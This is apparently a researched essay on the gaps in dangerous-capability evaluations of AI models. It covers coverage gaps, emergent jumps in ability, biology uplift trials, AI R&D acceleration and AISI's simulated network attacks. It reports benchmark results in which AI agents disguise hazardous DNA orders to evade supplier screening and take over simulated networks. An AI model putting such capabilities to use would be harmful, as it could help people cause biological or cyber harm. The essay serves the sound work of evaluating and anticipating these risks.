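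However, retries help less when the failures share a cause. If the model lacks a piece of knowledge that the theft requires, its fortieth attempt will fail for the same reason as its first. If each attempt has a 0.017 chance of success, the chance that at least one of forty succeeds could be anywhere from 0.017 to 0.69, depending on how the failures overlap.

The Fréchet bounds assume that a step succeeds as often within the pathway as in its own test. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that this assumption can fail even for a very simple task. They gave models a table that paired words with numbers and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived, so the models needed no knowledge or planning of their own. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But without the chance to reason before answering, even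 the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

Part of the decline came from the length of the task, since accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones. Inserting wrong answers lowered accuracy further. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes, so how earlier steps affect later ones can change between model generations. Researchers can use cyber ranges to measure the size of such differences on longer attacks.

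### Why the whole can rise suddenly

Multiplication also makes it hard to predict when a model will become dangerous. The table shows what happens to a pathway of ten independent steps as a model improves equally at all of them.

| Success rate at each step (also the average) | Success rate for the whole pathway |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.70 | 0.028 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
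| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

In a pathway of ten independent steps with equal success rates, raising the average success rate per step from 0.5 to 0.7 adds less than three percentage points to the success rate of the whole pathway. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 32. Gains at high accuracy matter even more for longer pathways. Sinha and colleagues show that, if steps are independent and errors can't be corrected, a model with accuracy p per step can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. For an even chance of success, this is about 7 steps at an accuracy of 0.9, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. The remaining errors on a component test can therefore decide whether a long attack is possible, even when models already score 99 per cent and the test may look finished.

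Researchers have argued about similar jumps since 2022, when Wei and colleagues described *emergent abilities*, which are absent from smaller language models but appear suddenly in larger ones. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and translation from a few examples as examples of such abilities. They worried people who evaluate dangerous capabilities, because tests of one model might give no warning about the abilities of the next.

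The following year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from the way researchers scored the models. Suppose a test counts a five-digit answer as correct only if all five digits are right. As accuracy per digit rises smoothly from 0.5 to 0.9, the score jumps from 0.03 to 0.59. A metric that gives credit for each digit shows steady progress. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts".

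For a dangerous capability, that explanation is less reassuring than it sounds. A thief who completes nine of the ten steps gets no data, so the all-or-nothing metric is the one that tracks the harm. Still, evaluators can apply the argument by measuring components on smooth scales and watching for improvement before the whole pathway starts to work. This would provide a warning if the list included the bottleneck and the bottleneck improved gradually.

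Later work found that some abilities do not improve gradually on any of the usual metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two sets of exam questions. Performance began to improve only once the models' error in predicting text fell below a certain level. This was true for accuracy and for two continuous metrics, including the probability the model gave the correct answer.

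Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models for the cause of sudden jumps in ability. They used Pythia, a family of small public models saved at many points during training, with ten random starting points for each of five sizes. On one task, continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then shot up between one saved version and the next, just as the model learned which earlier parts of the text to attend to. The task needed two attention patterns, one for finding the previous item and one for copying. When the researchers inserted the learned patterns into the version saved just before the jump, they recovered most of the ability. A skill that evaluators would list as one component can therefore depend on several parts that must all be in place.

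The timing of the jump depended partly on chance. Larger models made it earlier on average, and some small ones never did. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found a related effect in models adding numbers longer than those in their training data. At many sizes, the results fell into a high group and a low group depending on the random starting point, so the same experiment could show either a sudden breakthrough or smooth progress. These were small models on simple tasks, and we can't infer from these results how often a skill needed for a real attack would appear this way. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

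### The objection from general ability

A defender of short lists could accept this arithmetic and still doubt that it matters much in practice, because models that are better at one thing tend to be better at most others. If the missing components improve along with the listed ones, a higher score on the list should still mean a more dangerous model.

There is good evidence that abilities rise together. The research group Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between the benchmarks' rankings of models. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for those in different categories. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting) with scores on the same twelve benchmarks, and found that a single underlying dimension accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in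 scores.

Zhu's study also tested a situation similar to a missing component. He removed each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of those eleven explained 77 per cent of the variation. Using three dimensions instead of one average raised this to 81 per cent, so the average had missed a little information. This was an easier test than a real coverage gap, because each prediction could still draw on the other three professional and agentic benchmarks.

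These correlations support using an incomplete list to rank models, especially when one is clearly ahead, but the ranking is less reliable when two models are close. If scores roughly follow bell curves, two benchmarks with a rank correlation of 0.73 will put nearly a quarter of all pairs of models in opposite orders. The correlation also partly reflects when the models were released. Zhu found that release date explained about half the variation along the main dimension, and he recommends that buyers choosing between models compare ones released around the same time.

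But release decisions also depend on how far a model is from a threshold, and a ranking doesn't provide that distance. The data theft example, with eight listed components and two missing ones, can illustrate this with three hypothetical models that improve at everything.

| Model | Each listed component | Each missing component | Whole pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.0017 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.017 |
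| C | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

The listed average ranks all three models correctly. But it rises by ten points from A to B, when the chance of theft stays below 2 per cent, and by only five points from B to C, when the chance reaches 24 per cent. If the threshold is a 10 per cent chance of success, as in the insider example from Gekker and colleagues, C has crossed it and B has not. We can't tell from the listed scores where between 0.90 and 0.95 the crossing occurs. It could even occur below 0.80, because model A would have had a 14 per cent chance of completing the theft if it had managed the missing steps 90 per cent of the time.

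Evaluators have long wanted a scale that shows this distance. METR (2024) asked for a continuous and "evenly-spaced" measure of dangerous capabilities, which would let developers describe their safety buffer and judge how soon they would need new protections. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that statistical indices of general ability, which may appear to provide such a measure, get their spacing from their assumptions. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, uses the same S-shaped curve to relate ability to scores on every benchmark. Other curves can fit the data about as well, and they would keep the models in roughly the same order but change the distances between them.

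Zhu built a price index from benchmark scores and then removed the benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions during training. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new versions, but the index itself moved by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. The correction therefore matters for measuring the rate of change, though it can be ignored when the index is used only to rank models.

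Evaluators could try to calibrate the average against end-to-end tests. They would run these tests on several models, plot the results against each model's average on the listed components, and find the average at which the whole pathway reaches the threshold. This can work if the relationship between listed and missing components stays the same in new models, but it may shift when training methods change. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one dimension explained 92 per cent of the variation on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent after models trained for extended reasoning arrived. The later figure is based on only four models, so it is a reason to recheck a calibration but does not prove that abilities have separated.

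Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes two explanations for why abilities rise together. In the "deep" explanation, a single ability underlies performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate and rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores look much the same either way. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent explanation in a second, weaker pattern in its data. Anthropic's Claude models did relatively well on agentic tasks but relatively poorly on vision and advanced mathematics, which seemed to reflect the company's priorities.

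If the deep explanation is right, performance on the missing components should follow performance on the listed ones fairly closely. If the contingent one is right, it could lag far behind, since few customers pay for help with staying hidden in someone else's network. It could also catch up abruptly when someone trains a model for that purpose, and then the list can even rank models in the wrong order. For example, a model might score 0.88 on each of the eight listed steps, slightly worse than model B, but have had special training that raises both missing steps to 0.6. Its chance of completing the theft would be 13 per cent, more than seven times that of model B, although its lower scores on the listed steps would make it look like the safer of the two.

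## Missing components: evidence from biology and AI research

The data theft example used invented success rates for its two missing steps. Researchers have measured real steps that earlier tests in biology and AI research left out, which gives some idea of how much such steps matter.

A component is missing from a task suite when two things are true:

- The pathway fails without it, given what the actor already has.
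- No result in the suite would change if the model, or the person using the model, became much better or worse at it while everything else stayed the same.

A written exam on swimming omits the ability to float, in this sense, because a candidate who can't float can get the same mark as one who can. The names of the tasks don't matter, so a suite can include a task called "laboratory skills" and still omit those skills if the task is a quiz. An end-to-end test includes every skill that affects its outcome, even skills the evaluators never thought of, but they can't tell from its score how good the model is at each one.

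### What developers' biology tests left out

A common threat model in biology is an amateur who uses a chatbot to help make a dangerous pathogen. In an audit for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined how eight developers were testing for this in June 2025. Four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about whether they ran such tests. Automatically graded questions made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

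Some of these questions were very hard. The Virology Capabilities Test asks how to fix problems in laboratory procedures, and expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. But Ho and Berg pointed out that the tests barely covered physical skill learned through practice and access to a well-equipped laboratory, two obstacles that sceptics consider decisive. For an amateur who has neither, both fit the definition of a missing component, and a chatbot's score on written questions doesn't depend on whether its user has any laboratory experience.

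Ho and Berg doubted that these omissions are decisive. Virologists do not seem to consider physical skill a much greater obstacle than the others, and many people already have access to a laboratory, so for them access isn't a missing component.

Outsiders also couldn't check whether unpublished tests filled the gaps. In one trial of bioweapon planning, people using only the internet scored 25 per cent, and Anthropic set its threshold at five times that score. Reaching 125 per cent would be possible only if the scale went above 100, and Anthropic had published neither the scale nor the marking scheme. Ho and Berg concluded that the existing tests gave no strong evidence that AI enables amateurs to make biological weapons, but that nobody could rule it out. They largely agreed with Anthropic's decision that year to apply stronger safeguards as a precaution.

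### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Later that month, the research organisation Active Site began an uplift trial, an experiment that compares people who have AI help with people who do not. The trial is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The team recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The models at first included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available near the end of the trial.

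Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks were accurate pipetting, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together, the tasks modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The team gave participants objectives but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had made them.

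The main outcome was whether people completed all three central tasks (cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production). Only nine did, four with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent). The rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

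Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of participants to succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, but far fewer did. Because so few finished, they estimate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, though it counts against a very large effect.

AI may have helped with some of the separate tasks. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in AI's favour about 6 per cent of the time. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was statistically significant, at 79.7 against 62.5 per cent. Because the data were sparse, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplies success on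 a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance.

The AI group looked best on partial progress. When the team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on all but one, the last step of DNA assembly. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step in a task has passed the early ones, and the same people attempted several tasks. A few capable participants can therefore put their group ahead on many steps. A second model, which took the order of the steps into account, gave an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

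Averaging over the intermediate steps would have shown an advantage for AI, but counting completed workflows would have shown none. With only nine completions, we can't tell whether AI failed to help with the steps that stopped people, or whether it helped and the trial was too small to show it.

The trial filled one gap in the written tests but left others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, so participants did not have to acquire them. Participants also completed the steps as separate tasks rather than as one project. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from the results that participants could set up a working laboratory or carry out a whole project without more expertise or resources.

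### Similar models on written tasks

A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), tested novices with many of the same models but without a laboratory. It gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, on which the leading model had already outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists. Ten of the novices had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and most did a single coding task, either with or without AI.

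| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 153 | 57 |
| Time | 39 sessions of four hours | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Models | Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and others | Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and others |
| Measure | Share who completed three laboratory tasks | Accuracy of answers |
| Result with AI, relative to internet only | 0.79 times (0.24 to 2.62) | 4.16 times (2.63 to 6.87) |

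Four of the eight sets had results from experts working without AI, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of those four. If AI had raised the completion rate in the laboratory by the same factor of 4.16, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished instead of four.

However, the two ratios measure different things, and a success rate can't rise by as large a factor when people already do well unaided. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so even perfect help could have raised that rate by a factor of at most 1.8. This limit doesn't explain the result for the whole workflow, where the internet group's completion rate was low enough to allow a fifteenfold improvement.

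### Which components could explain the difference

Physical skill is the obvious candidate for the missing component, but the evidence is mixed. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see techniques demonstrated. However, physical skill was evidently not the bottleneck in cell culture, which more than half of the novices without AI taught themselves to do. Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor.

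DNA assembly went worse, partly because the models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology questions, already has a section on DNA assembly, and Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their scores on that section. When a model does well on the questions but gives bad advice in practice, the mismatch points to a proxy fault, which adding another component to the list would not fix.

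Other components are easier to overlook because the test supplies them. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language and include the details that matter. A novice whose experiment has failed must notice that something is wrong, work out which details are relevant, describe them, and then judge whether the answer they get makes sense. A written benchmark does the first three steps for the model and omits the last, because a program marks the answer and nobody has to act on it.

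Another possible explanation is that the models could have provided enough help, but the novices failed to get it from them. In the computer-based study, models working alone often outscored novices using the same models. In the laboratory, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, and everyone had received only four hours of training in using AI.

Poor questioning probably worsened the novices' results, but it is unlikely to account for the whole difference. The novices who worked at computers also used their models badly and still did four times as well as those without AI, although some of them had experience writing prompts. In the laboratory, people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. That comparison is also weak, because people who are struggling may ask more questions.

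Bad questioning counts as a missing component if the threat model assumes an untrained amateur, because the skill of questioning a chatbot is then part of the pathway, and a suite that never tests it has a coverage gap. If the threat model assumes a skilled team, bad questioning is an elicitation failure, because the novices' mistakes hide what the model can do. The trial is therefore better evidence of what mid-2025 models did for amateurs than of those models' limits, and it is weak evidence about current models, which are several generations newer.

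### What written benchmarks are still good for

*The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, from SecureBio, the non-profit behind the Virology Capabilities Test, responds to critics who object that benchmarks don't measure the real obstacles. It concedes much of the objection and accepts that uplift trials in real laboratories are more convincing, but defends benchmarks on cost and speed. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and far less to run on each new model, while a trial large enough to give clear results costs millions. Safety researchers might manage such a trial once a year, and developers release models much more often.

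SecureBio also argues that benchmarks can help rule out a danger. If a model clearly lacks knowledge that a pathway requires, even under good elicitation, it probably can't supply that knowledge to anyone. This argument holds even if the benchmark omits other components, because failure at one necessary step is enough to block the pathway. A high score doesn't establish the danger in the same way. Ho and Berg likewise treat poor results as a good sign but good results as highly ambiguous.

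The more ambitious part of SecureBio's proposal is to connect the two kinds of evidence. Researchers would search a trial's records for points where AI helped or misled people, then check whether a cheap test detects the same differences between models. SecureBio calls such tests "correlates of uplift", after the blood measurements that stand in for clinical outcomes in vaccine research. The wrong DNA sequences in the Active Site trial would be a good place to start, because a program can check a sequence. It would be much harder to build a cheap test of whether a chatbot can teach someone to handle cells.

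A vaccine researcher would want several trials before trusting a correlate of protection, but SecureBio considers the Active Site trial the only uplift study so far with enough participants. Active Site plans more trials to study other threat models and address problems with the method.

### A suite that lists its own omissions

SecureBio staff also built *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), and they are unusually open about what it covers. It tests whether AI agents can do three jobs on the way to obtaining a hazardous DNA sequence: designing DNA fragments, disguising them from the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and programming a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. The researchers recruited biologists with programming experience for comparison. Scores run from 0 to 1.

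| Task | Experts' mean score | Best model's mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Designing fragments | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Evading order screening | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Programming the robot | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the three tasks do not cover every step of the chain. They list the relevant abilities, give an example task for each, and mark those the suite already tests. Buying materials and analysing data are on the list but not yet in the suite. According to Liu and colleagues, the most important limitation is that an agent can complete most of the work by writing code.

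That emphasis on code also distorts the comparison with people. Biologists normally design fragments with dedicated software or by hand, and some of the experts lost marks through programming errors. The table therefore probably overstates the models' lead over biologists.

The suite gives partial credit for each criterion that an agent satisfies, so a score of 0.78 does not mean that the agent succeeded in 78 per cent of its attempts. Multiplying the three scores therefore would not give a valid estimate of a model's chance of completing all three steps.

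The suite has another gap that does not appear in its list of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused the task of evading order screening on every attempt, and Liu and colleagues left refusals out of the scores, so these three models have no result for that component. An average of their other two scores would omit the step on which the other models did worst.

In a separate experiment, the team tested whether results on the robot task carried over to a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the program for a robot while a person set up the equipment, told the model where the materials were and passed on error messages. All three attempts produced correctly assembled DNA. Such a robot does some of the handling that novices would otherwise have to learn, so physical skill could be a missing component for an amateur working by hand but matter much less for one with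 the right machine.

### Choosing experiments in AI research

In AI research, the abilities that tests covered best were also the easiest to grade. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides the work into implementation (writing code, fixing it and running experiments) and *research taste* (deciding which problems are worth solving, which experiments to run and what to conclude from the results).

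Many tests of software and machine learning engineering give the model a goal and check what it builds. When the goal already determines what to build, these tests omit research taste, because a model could become much better at choosing experiments without any change in its score. End-to-end tests, in which an agent tries to improve an AI system by any means it chooses, measure taste and implementation together. An agent that fails such a test may have picked a poor experiment or written bad code for a good one.

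TasteVal separates the two by splitting the work between two agents. The model under test is the Researcher, which describes experiments in words and never writes the code for them. The Coder writes and runs the code and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it is not told whether the Researcher is a model or a person.

The eight tasks cover work such as selecting training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Each run has a budget of 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and 120 hours of clock time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task with the same Coder and budget, after paid time to study the relevant field, and the best attempt on each task set the standard. The main measure is the *compute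 multiplier*:

multiplier = computing time the expert needed to reach a score ÷ computing time the model needed to reach it

The comparison uses the lower of the two runs' final scores. If the expert took 40 hours to reach that score and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn then take a geometric mean over runs and tasks, so a model that is ten times as efficient as the expert on one task and a tenth as efficient on another is rated equal to the expert.

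Of the 20 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide mainly because results differ between tasks, often by a factor of ten or more, so a different set of eight tasks could have given a noticeably different figure. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 cost an average of 282 dollars a run, compared with 9,123 dollars for the experts.

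The pace of improvement depends on the measure. The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. But the quality of the models' final results, ignoring how much computing time they used, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. These trends can both be true if extra computing time brings smaller and smaller gains late in a run, because a slightly better result then corresponds to a large saving in time.

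Splitting the work could have held the models back by hiding the code from the Researcher. To check this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80 doing both and 0.84 with the work split, a difference well within the margin of error.

The experts were still better at distinguishing real improvements from random variation. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a gain.

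### What TasteVal leaves out in turn

Each task comes with a quick, reliable way to score progress, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, either drop could be due to chance. The lower figures also understate how the models would compare with experts who lacked the scoring method, because the experts in the study had it. Still, deciding how to measure progress is part of research, and the standard test leaves it out by supplying the scoring method, much as a biology benchmark supplies a well-formed question.

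Original ideas are another possible gap. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final results by how original the methods were. Most followed a known recipe, combined known parts or modified a known part. Neither these results nor the experts' contained a part that was new to the literature. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something, so the finding doesn't show that people have an ability that models lack.

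The test does not cover the choice of problem, because every Researcher is given one, as Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge. This gap affects their forecast. They put their result into the AI Futures Model, which predicts the pace of AI progress, and assumed that research taste would keep improving at the recent rate. The median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and if models improve more slowly at choosing problems than at choosing experiments, the forecast date is too early.

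Some evidence suggests that problem choice does lag. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Political science is very different from AI research, but the result shows that models can improve on study design without improving equally on the choice of questions.

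*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their research proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of each field but fell far short on concrete approaches. However, the comparison measures agreement with other researchers, so an excellent idea that nobody else had would score badly.

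Problem choice is left off the list in large part because it is hard to grade. Evaluators cannot wait several years to learn which research proposal would have been more successful. In TASTE, an Anthropic benchmark, the task is to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, and the answers come from experienced researchers. Its 92 comparisons were selected because people tended to agree on them, yet Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree with the answers only 77 per cent of the time.

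### Measuring overall progress instead

Evaluators can avoid listing the components of AI research by asking whether research as a whole has sped up. The result then reflects every skill that affects the pace of progress, including skills no one thought to test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took this approach. According to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

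METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The published measurement behind this conclusion is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

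An overall measure shows that progress has sped up but not why. More computing power or more staff could have the same effect as better AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. Readers can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

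Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the overall result to what AI must be doing for researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her starting point is that a model's capability depends on both better methods and more computing power for training. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve about two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. She then assumes that the discovery of better methods depends equally on researchers' labour L and on the computing power C available for experiments:

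rate of discovery ∝ √(L × C)

If C is unchanged, a rate two to three times as high requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times as much because each further improvement is harder to find, but she stresses that the estimate is very uncertain. Her figure is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

Under the same formula, an evaluator who tested only implementation would miss the gains from choosing better experiments. Faster coding increases L, while better experiments make each hour of computing go further, which has the same effect as increasing C. If the multiplier of 2.3 from TasteVal applied to full-scale research, it would speed up discovery by a factor of about 1.5 even if coding did not improve. That is a large assumption, since TasteVal uses one chip at a time and gives its Researchers unusually clear problems.

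METR's approach still has some of the coverage problem, because its index combines benchmark scores. If models are improving quickly at tasks with clear answers and slowly at everything else, the index will show the fast improvement. The result also depends on which models are compared. When METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of 1.4 times instead of 1.9. That could mean the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

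A measure of overall progress also detects an acceleration only after it has begun, which limits its use as a warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought they might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. In the week of METR's review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra judged from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it.

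*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights that METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. This does not show that models are good at every part of research. The pace of progress at Anthropic reflects the work of people and AI together, and people can still choose the problems. If models are poor at choosing problems, the weakness may not slow the company down until it hands that job over to them too.

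## When the parts must work together

Even a list that includes every component leaves out interactions, the effects that appear only when components work together. Evaluators can detect an interaction by comparing a model's success rate at a step in the full pathway with its rate when they test that step separately. The rates can differ because in the full pathway the model has to start from the results of its own earlier steps, rather than from a starting point the evaluators prepared.

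The table illustrates five forms of interaction with two examples, planning a holiday and attacking a network.

| Form | Planning a holiday | Attacking a network |
|---|---|---|
| Errors accumulate | A wrong flight date leads to a wrong hotel date | A wrong guess about one machine misdirects the steps that follow |
| Details to remember | Which bookings allow refunds | Which password opens which machine |
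| Choices between branches | Train or plane | Which of twenty machines to try first |
| Recovery from one's own mistakes | Noticing the wrong date and rebooking | Noticing a broken connection and restoring it |
| Skills that make up for each other | Bad at reading maps, good at asking directions | No suitable tool, but able to write one |

A model does worse on the whole pathway than its separate scores suggest when its errors accumulate, or when it forgets details, makes bad choices or fails to recover from mistakes. It does better than those scores suggest when its strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another.

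### Narrow tasks and a simulated network

AISI tests cyber skills both separately and together. Each of its narrow tasks gives a model a self-contained system with a weakness to find and exploit. The tasks cover skills such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 of these tasks. The easiest 18 need a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 are designed for people with ten or more years in the field.

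AISI's other kind of test is a simulated attack on a whole network. The best known, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking full control of it. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in from outside.

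In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete this simulation, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. These figures imply that Mythos Preview's seven unsuccessful attempts averaged about 18 steps, which is more than halfway, without taking over the network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint (a newer saved version) of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

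The narrow tasks were by then too easy to distinguish these models. Six of them take an expert eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI lifted a limit on its computing budget. An evaluator with only these tasks would have seen almost perfect scores from both models. The Last Ones takes experts longer than any of the narrow tasks, so comparing results on it with results on those tasks doesn't separate the difficulty of joining skills from the difficulty of a longer job.

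Two open models, whose weights anyone can download, also compared less well with Claude models on the simulation than on the narrow tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on narrow tasks at all four levels of difficulty. On the simulation, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, matching only Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, but in the simulation it did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the leading models on cyber tasks.

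This difference matters for policy because the gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. The narrow tasks suggest they have about four months, and the simulation suggests nearly seven. AISI has far fewer simulations than narrow tasks, so it treats the simulation result as weaker evidence.

AISI also cautions that a record of how far a model got is not enough to tell why it stalled. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the security skill for the next step, or it may have been unable to keep planning and acting over such a long attack. If it lacked a skill that none of the narrow tasks tests, the narrow suite is missing a component. If it could have done the step in isolation, the problem is an interaction, and adding more narrow tasks would not reveal it. Evaluators could investigate by starting the model at the step where it stalled, with everything it should have collected by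 then. If it then succeeded, that would suggest its difficulty was in reaching the step with what it needed.

### A harder network without defenders

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 soon came close to completing The Last Ones, according to a chart described in The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, so AISI built harder simulations. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for the hardest so far, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for the model to find.

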